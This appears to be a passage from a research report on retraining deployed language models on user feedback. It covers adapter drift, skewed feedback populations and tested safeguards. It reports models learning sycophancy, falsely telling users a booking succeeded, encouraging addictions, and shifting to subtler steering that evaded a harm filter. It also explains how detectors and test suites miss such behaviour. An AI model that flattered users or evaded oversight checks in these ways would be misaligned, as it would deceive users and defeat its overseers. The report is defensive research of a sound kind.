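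One direction can also affect answers on every topic. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, the traits that grew under continued DPO grew inside rank-16 adapters, and restarting mostly prevented the growth. Very few examples were enough to give a model a trait. For hopelessness, 14 examples raised the score above 5 out of 100, 16 raised it above 40, and 18 raised it above 80. For sycophancy, 18 examples also raised the score above 80, on test questions that ranged from medication to car insurance.

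Biderman, Shuttleworth, Ashkboos and their colleagues measured abilities that a model might lose, but drift also includes new tendencies. An assistant could start praising every business plan and still score as well as before on school science questions, and none of the three studies would have detected the change. The studies are therefore fairly good evidence that training only an adapter protects knowledge, at least in a single training run, but weak evidence that it protects honesty.

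### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues also looked at what LoRA does to the weights. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each part responds to one pattern in the incoming numbers (v), produces one pattern in the output (u), and has a strength σ. Full training mostly adjusted the strong parts that were already there. LoRA often added strong parts unlike any in the original matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. Formally, a pattern in the trained matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity to every original pattern is below a chosen threshold.

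In RoBERTa, the number of intruders correlated almost perfectly with the amount of forgetting (rank correlation 0.97) but had no clear relation to accuracy on the new task. To test whether intruders caused the forgetting, the team weakened them after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening original parts of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the improvement did not come simply from shrinking the weights.

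Intruders are a particular problem for repeated training. The team trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, each time merging the finished adapter into the model's weights and starting a new one. LoRA and full training performed equally well after the first task. As more tasks followed, the LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully trained model did, and those with the lowest ranks forgot fastest. Each new task had added its own intruders, which accumulated. In Biderman and colleagues' single training runs, by contrast, the lowest ranks had forgotten least.

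The experiment used RoBERTa, a small, old model, to sort sentences into categories, which is far from conversation. It also trained the model on six different tasks rather than on the same task six times. But it shows that a result from one round of LoRA training may not hold for several. Merging also loses LoRA's main advantage, because the base model is no longer frozen and the developer can't recover the original without a saved copy.

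Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping separate adapters for separate tasks. This works if the system can match each request to the right adapter. It doesn't help when a new adapter is meant to replace the previous one for the same users and the same work.

### Adapters in a nightly loop

Kongsilp tested whether a different adapter could stop the shopping assistant's decline. In these runs the assistant judged its own work while also hearing the user's words, a method that had let many failed attempts into its training data. The four designs were:

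- one adapter that keeps training, as in the other experiments
- the same, with a learning rate that halves every four days
- a new rank-8 adapter every two days, added to older ones that stay frozen
- the same, with each new adapter smaller than the last, from rank 8 down to rank 1.

Each design ran five times. On day 7 the average scores were between 46 and 53, below their peaks of a few days earlier. By day 14 they had fallen to between 26 and 38, and even the best design had lost more than a quarter of its peak score. A single continuing adapter trained on true outcomes reached 64 by day 14 and stayed between 55 and 64 for the rest of a year.

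This suggests that the choice of lessons mattered more than the adapter. The comparison is imperfect, since only one year-long run trained on true outcomes, and the self-judging runs also trained on second attempts and preference pairs. Kongsilp also never tried restarting from the base model, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would have helped.

Training on correct examples did not prevent every kind of drift either. In the customer-service experiment, the assistant with 1.7 billion parameters practised airline and retail tasks and trained only on conversations that had actually succeeded. It succeeded more often on airline tasks, so they supplied 72% of its training conversations, although there were more than twice as many retail tasks. After 30 days, its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks and fell from 11% to 6% on retail tasks. On telecom tasks, which it never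 practised, the rate fell from 32% to 10%.

Kongsilp treats changes of less than about ten points as noise. The airline and retail changes were that small, but the telecom change was not. Telecom scores fell in all six runs trained on true outcomes, three with this model and three with a smaller one. There was no untrained assistant for comparison, so each fall is measured from the run's own first day. The adapter was small, with rank 8 in only the top eight layers, but training it was evidently enough to damage a skill unrelated to the training. Switching the adapter off for telecom customers would restore the skill.

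### Continue, stack or restart

A developer who trains adapters over several rounds has three main options. They can continue training the last round's adapter on the new data. They can freeze that adapter and add a new one on top, so that the model uses the sum of all of them. Or they can restart from the base model and train on all the data collected so far.

Yoo, Li and colleagues (2025) compared all three in *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems*. They turned Llama-3.2 1B, a small Meta model, into a recommender that predicts which product a person will review next on Amazon. They trained it first on the earliest 60% of the reviews, then on four later blocks in chronological order. The last column of the table gives the share of users whose next musical instrument or accessory was among the model's top five guesses. Without any updates, that share was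 1.66%.

| Schedule | What it keeps | What it loses | What it costs | Correct in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue one adapter | Recent preferences, and older learning that survives | Older learning that new data overwrites | One adapter, trained on new data only | 1.81% |
| Stack on frozen adapters | Everything earlier adapters learned, including what is out of date | Ability to follow changing tastes | One more stored adapter per round | 1.34% |
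| Restart on pooled data | All the data, old and new counted equally | Emphasis on recent preferences | Storing all data and training on it again each round | 1.70% |

Stacking did worse than leaving the model unchanged. It did much better when the researchers gave each block entirely different users, which suggests that it suits separate tasks rather than users whose tastes change. Stacking also improved to 1.82% when each new adapter began as a copy of the previous one.

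The gap between continuing and restarting is tiny. Each later block had about 2,000 users, so the difference between 1.81% and 1.70% is roughly two people per block. Yoo and colleagues also tested restarting on only one of their three product categories. The advantage of continuing over plain stacking is better supported, because it also appeared for films and books.

Their results also support training an adapter instead of all the weights. When they trained all the weights on each new block, the model scored 1.42% at a high learning rate and 1.71% at a low one, both below the single continuing adapter. Adapters also needed a low learning rate. With the rate from the first stage, a continuing adapter did worse than no update, and the best rate was five to ten per cent of the first-stage rate.

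Restarting takes more training than continuing, and the gap grows with each round. By the last block, restarting meant training on about 205,000 reviews, compared with about 18,000 for continuing. Over a hundred rounds of equal size, restarting every time takes about fifty times as much training. Stacking takes little training, but it gradually removes the low-rank limit. Together, 512 stacked adapters of rank 8 can change every direction in a 4096 by 4096 matrix, and a loop at Cursor's pace would produce that many in 107 days.

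Yoo and colleagues' own method had the best result, 1.93%. It keeps training one adapter but penalises changes from the previous round's version. As in the treaty example, such a penalty can slow drift without stopping it.

This ranking may even be reversed for a feedback loop. Yoo and colleagues reward a model for predicting what people will choose next, and they think restarting did worse because old data diluted the recent signal. If the recent signal is users' growing taste for flattery, diluting it is an advantage. But a restarted adapter can still relearn a trait from the pooled logs. The study couldn't measure either effect because its users wrote their reviews without seeing the model's recommendations.

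### The missing comparison

Public accounts don't show that the largest live loops use adapters, and Cursor retrains all of Composer's weights. The evidence on adapters therefore comes from small studies, most of which use fixed data or simulated users. Nobody has compared an adapter with full training inside the same feedback loop.

In such a test, researchers would start two copies of one model with the same users and train all the weights of one copy but only an adapter in the other. They would run many rounds under each of the three schedules. They would have to compare the copies at equal levels of user approval, because an adapter that has learned less from users will have drifted less. They would also need to measure sycophancy and performance on tasks that no user had asked for, in addition to running the usual tests of knowledge. If sycophancy rose equally fast in both copies, adapters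 would still make drift easier to undo, but they wouldn't limit it.

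## Whose signals does the model learn from?

A model can learn only from people whose reactions reach the training set, whether developers train an adapter or the whole model. These people are a small and unusual share of the product's users, so a model can fit their tastes closely and still suit most users badly.

### How users drop out of the data

Some people stop using the product. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used the company's internal coding assistant. A language model rated the mood of their messages over four weeks, and the researchers checked who came back in the next four. Those who didn't come back had been more negative on average. The link was weak (a correlation of 0.15), and people abandon tools for many reasons. But if unhappy users tend to leave, later training data will contain fewer of their complaints.

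New users also change whose signals the model learns from. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified users by whether their first names were typically masculine or feminine. Among active users whose names could be classified, about 80% had masculine names in ChatGPT's first few months, but only 48% did by June 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the share of usage from people with feminine names grew in the first quarter of 2026. Pooling the logs from every round helps protect against model collapse, but it also preserves the tastes of earlier users, who were a rather different group.

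Most users who stay rarely react to the model's responses. The Google developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and in 2% of conversations. Rating the mood of their messages gave a positive or negative signal on about 8% of turns, but roughly seven out of eight were negative. Contented users are easy to miss because they often just end the conversation, as Jin and colleagues point out. *Who's in Charge?* cautions that thumbs ratings may over-represent very good and very bad interactions.

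The balance between praise and complaint also varies widely between logs. Peng and colleagues' first sample from WildChat had 17 complaints for every compliment. Chatterji and colleagues also used a language model to look for satisfaction in follow-up messages, and by July 2025 they found more than four good interactions for every bad one. The two studies had different users, dates and labelling instructions, so either ratio may reflect the method as much as the chatbot. The ratio also varied by topic. Conversations about relationships, small talk and role play had more than seven good interactions for every bad one, compared with 2.7 for technical help. A training set of approved answers would therefore contain a larger share of small talk and a smaller share of code than users' requests do.

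Some users are more likely to give feedback than others. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation* (2024). Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have clicked thumbs up or down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. Of 78 respondents who had never given feedback, about a third said they hadn't known they could. The sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts and more than three quarters of respondents were under 35.

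Finally, some users don't allow developers to train on their chats. In 2025, people on ChatGPT's consumer plans could opt out. Chatterji and colleagues excluded those who did from their research sample, along with users who gave their age as under 18, users who weren't logged in, and conversations that users had deleted. A training set may follow different rules from a study, but it also leaves out anyone who opts out of training. If these people care more than others about privacy, for example, the model gets less evidence of how privacy-conscious users want it to handle personal details.

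### A thousand users, 3,900 votes

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users who vote for long or short answers. A hundred enthusiasts cast 30 votes each, and 80% of their votes favour long answers. The other 900 cast one vote each, and 30% of those favour long answers.

| | Enthusiasts | Everyone else | Total | Support for long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for long answers | 2,400 of 3,000 | 270 of 900 | 2,670 of 3,900 | 68% |
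| Users who prefer long answers | 80 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 350 of 1,000 | 35% |

A model trained on the raw votes would learn to write long answers, although nearly two thirds of users prefer short ones. The correction is to divide each vote by the number of votes its user cast. If U is the number of users, support for long answers becomes

(1/U) × Σ (user's votes for long answers / all of that user's votes).

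An enthusiast's 30 votes together now count as much as anyone else's single vote, and the result is 35%. Chatterji and colleagues faced the same choice when they sampled messages. In one sample, users counted in proportion to how much they wrote, and another included at most six messages from each user.

This correction works only for people who vote. Suppose another 9,000 people use the assistant but never vote. If none of them likes long answers, true support among all users is 3.5%, and if all of them do, it is 93.5%. No weighting can narrow that range without an assumption about the silent users. For example, weighting voters to match the ages and countries of all users helps only if silent users have the same tastes as voters of the same age and country.

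People who leave are even harder to account for, because they also disappear from the list of users. Suppose the assistant gives the original thousand users long answers, and each round 10% of those who prefer short answers leave while everyone else stays. After six rounds, only about 345 of the 650 people who preferred short answers remain, along with all 350 who preferred long ones. Even a count with one vote per person would now show a majority for long answers, although nobody has changed their mind. To find out what had happened, the developer would have to ask the people who left.

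### What averaging does to conflicting tastes

Even if everyone votes, one model can't give everyone what they want. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extended Ferbach and colleagues' theory of repeated selection to users who differ. In their model, the appeal of an output y is a shared score r(y) plus a random personal taste ε(y). If users choose from very many candidates, only an average matters:

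Q(y) = average of e^(r(y) + ε(y)).

Q(y) replaces e^(r(y)) in Ferbach and colleagues' formula, so without reference data, retraining leaves only the outputs with the highest Q, even if a minority loves some of the others.

Suppose 60% of users prefer long emails and 40% prefer short ones, and each user gives the preferred kind four times the weight of the other. Then Q is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 for long emails and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 for short ones. If the model starts by writing equal numbers of each, after ten rounds 92% of its emails are long, and eventually all of them are.

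Zhao and colleagues also proved that, without reference data, a limited change in users' tastes can lead to a very different final model. If two outputs are nearly tied, for example, a slight shift decides which one takes over. With enough reference data, the loop settles at a single outcome that changes only gradually with users' tastes. The proof of this requires the same share of reference data as Ferbach and colleagues' limit.

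The model treats personal taste as if a different person judged each candidate. Real users judge all the candidates themselves, and that changes the result. A formula from Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, fits this case better. They devised it for honest and malicious users, but it works for any two groups. For the email example it becomes

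p(y, t+1) = p(y, t) × [0.6 × e^(r₁(y)) / A₁ + 0.4 × e^(r₂(y)) / A₂],

where r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' rewards, and A₁ and A₂ are the averages of e^(r₁) and e^(r₂) over the current model's outputs.

With the same numbers, long emails now settle at 67% instead of 100%. As short emails become rarer, the people who like them still pick them out, which keeps them in the training data. This works only if users have enough emails to choose from. If they see four at a time, the share of long ones settles at about 82%. If they see only two, it reaches 100%, because people who want a short email are increasingly offered two long ones. So whether a minority's taste survives may depend on how many options the product displays. These figures assume that tastes are fixed and that the model copies the chosen emails perfectly.

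A majority can also gain extra weight within a single round. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They built eleven training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on these sets with supervised training, sometimes followed by DPO, GRPO or both.

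On questions the training had covered, every method produced models that leaned further towards the larger group than their data did. Part of the reason is that if 70% of the examples give one answer, a model that always chooses its most probable answer will give that one every time. But the effect remained when the researchers compared the models' full probabilities, so this can't be the only cause. The effect was weaker when the models reasoned before answering, and it appeared with both LoRA and full training. If votes on email length behave like survey answers, even after weighting has corrected 68% to 35%, training on the resulting 65% preference for short answers could still produce a model that almost always gives them.

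### Deliberate skewing

Some users may react dishonestly in order to push the model in a particular direction, a risk that Meta's team prepared for with BlenderBot 3. Wei and Zhang studied how much such people can do when they pick outputs alongside honest users. If φ is their share of the users, r what honest users like and s what the others reward, then with many candidates the average of e^r changes in one round by

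(1 − φ) × Var(e^r)/avg(e^r) + φ × Cov(e^r, e^s)/avg(e^s).

The first term comes from honest users and is never negative. The second is positive if the dishonest users tend to pick things that honest users also like, and then the model keeps improving for honest users. If they tend to pick things that honest users dislike, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first, so the model is no longer guaranteed to end up with what honest users want. Adding real data is not enough to restore the guarantee. Counting each person once limits the influence of a few very active users, but not that of one person with many accounts.

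### Reweighting and the worst-served group

Whether training on balanced data can correct a skew that appears after several rounds depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues tested this with eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose political leanings ranged from almost wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. Further supervised training on a roughly even mix of Republican and Democratic answers returned every version to the middle. With DPO, an even mix left them close to where they had started, and the most one-sided versions needed a clear majority of the other party's answers. Some training sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore balance with any mix.

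Correct weights may therefore come too late for a loop that uses DPO. The developer could overcorrect, but that requires knowing how far the model has already moved. Replacing a skewed adapter with a new one trained on the reweighted data may be safer.

Reweighting by user still maximizes average satisfaction. In the voting example, if the assistant writes long answers a fraction q of the time, people who prefer long answers get what they want a fraction q of the time, and everyone else does a fraction 1 − q of the time. Average satisfaction is highest at q = 0, where the 35% of users who prefer long answers never get them and the other 65% always get what they want.

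Training for the worst-served group maximises the lower of the two figures instead. The best choice is then q = 0.5, which satisfies each group half the time and cuts the average from 65% to 50%. This protects a minority but makes everyone else worse off. It also requires the developer to know who belongs to which group, and it can't help a group that never reacts, because that group has no score to raise. It can also do harm. If the worst-served users are the 2% in Williams and colleagues' simulation who reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, this objective would push the model to encourage that behaviour. None of the feedback-loop experiments described so far used this objective, so the argument for it here rests on the arithmetic.

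### Separate adapters

If the assistant can tell the two groups apart, it doesn't have to compromise between them, because one adapter can write long answers and another short ones. The groups could be the customers of one company, and Cursor has considered specialising its model by organisation. The finest division is one adapter per person, which Sui and colleagues examined in October 2026.

One study compared several ways of personalising Llama-2-7B, including its own system of shared adapter parts and eight numbers per user. Two of the six tasks were predicting how a given person would tag a film and how they would categorise a news article.

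| Method | Film tags correct | News categories correct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the task, no personalisation | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| The same, with the user's past records in the prompt | 55.2% | 81.7% |
| A private adapter for each user | 61.9% | 80.1% |
| Shared parts and eight numbers per user | 64.5% | 82.2% |

So users didn't need private adapters on these tasks. For news, a private adapter was less accurate than putting the user's past records in the prompt. Most of the gain in Sui and colleagues' system came from the shared parts, since accuracy on film tags fell only to 63.4% when they removed the eight numbers.

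Sharing also helped with new users. With one past record per person, the system categorised 80.6% of news articles correctly, compared with 79.3% for private adapters. Counting the shared parts, the system needs less storage than private adapters once there are 17 users.

A person may not even be the right unit for learning preferences. A tenant may want a two-sentence email to the landlord but a long explanation of a lease. The researchers measured how much each of eight shared directions of change helped with different requests. Differences between requests by the same user accounted for 83% of the variation for film tags and 61% for news.

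The tests used fixed records of what people had written or chosen, and nobody reacted to a retrained model. They show that a few numbers can capture much of what distinguishes one user from another, but they don't show that updating those numbers in a loop would be safe. Eight numbers leave little room for odd changes, but if one of the shared parts makes the model more flattering, changing those numbers might be enough to strengthen that part's effect.

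### A small loop around each person

Williams and colleagues expect private adapters to make harmful behaviour worse. Other users' complaints can offset one user's taste for flattery in a shared adapter, but not in a private one. Personalisation could therefore replace one large feedback loop with millions of small ones, each harder to inspect.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. In the study, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal disputes adapted from posts on a Reddit forum, where readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

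Each model answered without context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The last two columns give the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | With chat history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
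| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

Memory profiles had the largest effect on sycophancy in three of the five models. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suggest may matter more than the profiles' contents. When the researchers replaced the chat history with unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama, so some of the effect had nothing to do with the user. The Llama figures are less reliable because many long contexts made the model produce gibberish, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

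In a second test, two of the models explained political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. A chat history improved the match only if the model could work out the student's politics from it, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

GPT 5.1's results suggest that a model can have a lot of information about a user without becoming more agreeable. *Who's in Charge?* proposes that a model that remembers a user's values could even be less likely to distort that person's judgement. For instance, it might flatter a user less if they have said they want blunt criticism.

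Jain and colleagues changed only what the models read, not their weights, so removing the history or profile would have restored the original behaviour. The study shows that information about a user can immediately make a model more sycophantic, but not that retraining on that user's reactions would increase the sycophancy with each round.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning real users to a shared, group or private adapter, and retraining each adapter for many rounds on its own users' reactions. A fourth group would get a memory profile but no retraining, to separate the effect of context from that of the feedback loop. After every round, each version would give advice on disputes in which outsiders had already judged the user to be wrong. The researchers would also need to pay a random sample of users for their opinions, including people who never vote, and to contact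 users who leave. If private adapters became more sycophantic than the shared one while users approved of both equally, the objection to personalisation would be right.

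## Which safeguards have been tested, and what did they do?

One way to protect a feedback loop is to count each voter only once, however often they react. Developers can also intervene when they log reactions, turn them into training examples, train the model and release it. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards inside a running loop, but the evidence for others comes from a single round, a simulated recommender or a formula.

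### Random outputs and held-out users

A log covers only what the model did, so one remedy is to select some of its actions at random. Cursor's Tab, for example, hides suggestions with a predicted acceptance rate below 25%. If Cursor showed one in a thousand of these at random, programmers' reactions would show whether they should have been hidden. If Tab hid a suggestion on a tenth of its 400 million daily requests, Cursor would collect about 40,000 reactions a day.

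Random choices also make it easier to correct for the old model's tendencies, because they reduce the large weights that the correction gives to rare outputs. Suppose an assistant writes short emails 1% of the time, and the developer makes it choose the length by coin toss on 5% of requests. Short emails then make up about 3.5% of the log, and their weight falls from 100 to 29.

A language model can't choose at random from all possible texts, because nearly all of them are gibberish. The developer has to pick the alternatives, for example by asking for a different length or switching the adapter off. Switching the adapter off for a random 1% of requests also shows how today's users react to the original model. Because that model stays the same, a change in their reactions over time means that the users or their requests have changed.

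The evidence comes from simpler systems, mainly Jiang and colleagues' simulated recommender, where random choices slowed the drift in users' interests but didn't stop it. Random choices also can't correct users' judgement, because people who enjoy flattery will give a flattering answer a thumbs-up even if the system picked it at random.

Held-out users receive every new version of the model, but the developer never trains on their reactions. If approval rises among the users who supply training data but not among the held-out users, the model has fitted the users who supply the data too closely. The developer should choose the held-out users at random before the first round, and the group has to be large. With 1,000 ratings from each group and approval near 50%, a gap of four percentage points could still be due to chance. If users rated answers as often as BlenderBot's users did, collecting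 1,000 ratings would take about 14,000 answers per group.

Sui and colleagues used held-out users in this way on fixed records, to check that the directions of change they had found also fitted new users. None of the accounts of live loops described earlier mentions a held-out group. Held-out users also can't expose a fault that everyone likes, because approval would rise both among them and among the other users.

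### Unclear reactions and verified outcomes

A developer can leave a user's reaction out of training if its meaning is unclear. Kongsilp's stricter reader excluded such reactions and kept out most of the bad lessons, but the shopping assistant's gains still faded within two months, perhaps because so few lessons remained.

Training on verified outcomes held up much better in the same loop, but in the customer-service experiment the model still lost skill on telecom tasks.

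Few developers can verify every outcome, but checking a random sample would show which user reactions to trust. In that experiment, approval followed 50% of successes and 6% of failures on retail tasks, but 6% of successes and 30% of failures on airline tasks. If 11% of retail tasks and 28% of airline tasks succeed, as they did for the larger assistant at the start, about half of the approved retail conversations would be successes, compared with only 7% of the approved airline conversations. In a sample of 200 airline conversations, about 47 would end in approval, and only about three of those would be successes. A developer who saw this would stop training on airline customers' approval.

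Jackson and colleagues expect users' reactions to become rarer but clearer as coding agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That would bring reactions closer to verified outcomes, if users can see whether the result works.

### Which earlier model the KL penalty refers to

In the treaty example, the model initially went along with a wrong date 20% of the time. That rate leveled off at 40% when the KL penalty was measured from the original model, but reached 83% in three rounds when the penalty was measured from the previous round's model.

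The size of the penalty explains the difference. The three steps have KL distances of 0.11, 0.12 and 0.08 when each is measured from the previous model, or about 0.3 in total. The distance from 20% to 83% is 0.93 when measured from the original model. Several short steps therefore add up to a much smaller penalty than one long step, and with a moving reference there is no penalty for steps already taken. With a fixed reference, going from 40% to 83% would add 0.43 to the average reward but 0.82 to the penalty, so training stops at 40%.

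In general, if p₀(y) is the original probability of output y and r(y) its reward, the probability after t rounds is proportional to

- p₀(y) × e^(β × r(y)) with a fixed reference,
- p₀(y) × e^(t × β × r(y)) with a moving one.

If the reference moves, making a smaller update in each round only delays the drift. With β at 0.1 instead of 1, the rate takes 30 rounds rather than three to reach 83%. At Cursor's pace of one round every five hours, 30 rounds would take just over six days.

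A fixed reference restrains improvements as well as faults, and the limit it sets holds only while the reward stays the same. If users come to like agreement more, the rate can still rise. A developer can adopt a newer reference from time to time, but should first compare it with the original so that any change in behaviour is deliberate.

Experiments support this reasoning only indirectly. Roe and colleagues continued DPO from round to round with a moving reference, using several penalty strengths, and the "lucky" trait grew or held steady in most settings. Their restarted runs can't isolate the effect of a fixed reference, because restarting also changed the starting weights.

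### A penalty for agreeing

A KL penalty restrains every kind of change, whereas Shapira and colleagues derived one that targets sycophancy. They looked for a model that agrees with users' false beliefs no more often than it did before training, but otherwise stays as close as possible to the normally trained model. They proved that exactly one such model exists, and that the usual training objective leads to it if the reward becomes

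r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y),

where A is 1 if answer y agrees with a false belief in prompt x, and 0 otherwise. The right size for the penalty is

λ = max{0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights e^(βr) of the agreeing and correcting answers.

In the treaty example, agreeing earns one point more than correcting, so λ is 1 and the rate of agreement stays at 20%. The formula also works when average rewards are misleading. In the earlier example, agreeing usually earned nothing but occasionally earned 5. When β is 1, a λ of about 1.76 prevents agreement from rising from 20% to 59%. When β is 0.1, training already makes agreement less common, so λ is 0.

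Computing a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not suit new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single λ that stops sycophancy from rising on average. In a loop, this would keep the average rate from rising above the first model's, because no round would raise it above the previous round's.

The guarantee depends on detecting agreement reliably and knowing which beliefs are false. Suppose half of the agreeing answers in the treaty example state the wrong date openly, and the other half discuss the treaty as if the date were right. If the detector recognises only open agreement, the subtler kind still grows from 10% to 23% of all answers in one round with a one-point penalty. Total agreement rises from 20% to 32%, then to more than 50% after a second round that starts from the new model. Shapira and colleagues warn that training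 may exploit such errors in the detector.

They tested how often rewards favour agreement, but not the penalty itself. The closest test is in Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates how sycophantic an answer is from a reward model's internal activity as it scores that answer. They then subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the reward.

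For each of 300 poems, the user said whether they liked it, a language model wrote up to 32 comments, and the researchers kept the comment with the highest score. They measured how much more favourable the comments were when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. Choosing from more comments widened this gap with the original reward but narrowed it with the probe's penalty.

The penalty therefore reversed the effect of selection, but the researchers never retrained the language model that wrote the comments. A model trained against the probe for many rounds might learn kinds of flattery that the probe does not detect. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge that probes can be brittle, and they leave open how much the penalty reduces general performance. They also cite an earlier method that fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on answers that ignored the user's opinion. It reduced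 sycophancy by 20% on the kind of question used in training, but did not reduce it on questions about philosophy or politics.

### Safety data and filters in a running loop

Williams and colleagues tested two safeguards over many rounds of training, using the simulated users whose feedback had trained a model to lie about bookings and encourage addictions. They first mixed public safety data into every round, splitting its preference pairs into good and bad examples for KTO. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set.

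This result may still be consistent with the theory that outside data stabilises a loop, because the theory assumes that the outside data covers the same kinds of case as the loop. General safety data contains few conversations with a lottery addict whose notes describe them as gullible, so a model can learn to behave well on the safety data and badly with that user. This is probably why the safety data helped so little, although the researchers didn't test the explanation.

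The safety data also made the problem harder to detect. It improved the trained models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, but the models in the therapy setting kept encouraging users' harmful habits.

The other safeguard was a filter. GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and removed those in which the assistant had behaved harmfully, whatever the user's rating. The team tried four versions:

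- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a longer set of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with removal above 2
- the general instruction, with the removed answers used as bad examples instead of discarded.

Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. The benefits of the harm score and of using bad examples weren't additive when the two were combined. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to falsely tell users that a booking had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

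The researchers had expected the filter to work much better, and had given it extra help. In the booking setting, it could see the failed call, which the user couldn't, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. Even so, many of the booking and advice conversations that passed the filter were harmful.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. This fits the theory of repeated selection. Users still choose among the answers that pass the filter, and if they prefer the most indulgent ones, each round of retraining makes the model more indulgent.

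### Tests before a release

A test suite, like the one Cursor runs before each Composer release, gives every new version the same tasks. It can catch a sudden loss of coding ability, but it can miss a slow one if the company compares each version only with the one before it. A loss of half a point per round might look like noise, but with a round every five hours it would add up to about 17 points in a week. As with the KL penalty, comparing each version with a fixed early one would reveal the drift.

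Test suites also miss anything their designers didn't include. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, training often left scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests unchanged, even when every user rewarded harmful behaviour. The team suggests having a language model check conversations like those used in training. In their experiments, this worked for the open encouragement in the therapy and political settings, but less well for the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings. It also requires access to such conversations, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

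An A/B test measures how real users respond, which a fixed test suite can't. In Meta's A/B test, the twelfth version of its character model was less engaging than the reward model had predicted. But if users like a fault, an A/B test favours the faulty version. Williams and colleagues examined the version with the highest user ratings in each run, because a company would choose that one, and found that it was harmful. Averages can also miss harm to a small group, such as the 2% of users who were vulnerable in one of their experiments.

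GPT-4o's April 2025 update passed both kinds of check. OpenAI had safety tests that could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, whereas flattery harms ordinary users. OpenAI used tests for related faults, such as deception, mainly to track progress, and they rarely blocked a release. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but they had no measurement to weigh against the favourable A/B results.

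### Watching a release and undoing it

A slow rollout gives a new version to a small share of users first, so fewer people encounter a fault before the company notices it. OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on a Thursday, finished on Friday and then watched it for two days before deciding something was wrong. There were 500 million weekly users, so a first stage of 1% would still have reached about five million people, enough to produce plenty of complaints.

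Slow rollouts are hard to combine with fast retraining. A one-week trial lasts as long as 34 rounds of retraining at Cursor's pace. If the company kept training on fresh user reactions during the trial, the version being tested would be out of date before the trial ended.

Tracking how often a model does certain things can reveal faults that measures of approval miss. Cursor used this method to discover that Composer asked too many clarifying questions, and Han and colleagues used it to measure how often Meta AI said "bye". These are among the best real examples of a safeguard working, but they depended on someone choosing the right behaviour to count. A rate can also change because users ask for different things, so it helps to measure it on a fixed set of prompts as well as in live conversations.

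A rollback restores an earlier version, but that version may have the same fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. To undo the drift, a developer needs a version saved before it began, and if the drift was slow, it may be unclear when it began.

Restoring the weights also leaves the log unchanged. During the two days that OpenAI spent watching the update, a loop running at Cursor's pace would have released nine or ten versions, each trained on reactions to the one before. The restored model may learn the same fault again unless the developer removes those reactions from the log.

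After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests look good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, giving more weight to expert testers' impressions, and planning to let volunteers try some releases early. It also promised to explain known limitations when it announces updates.

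These changes address the specific failures of April 2025, but OpenAI's promise to make them isn't evidence that they work. Volunteers may also differ from ordinary users, as the enthusiasts who give feedback do. OpenAI didn't promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still described as often useful.

### What European law requires

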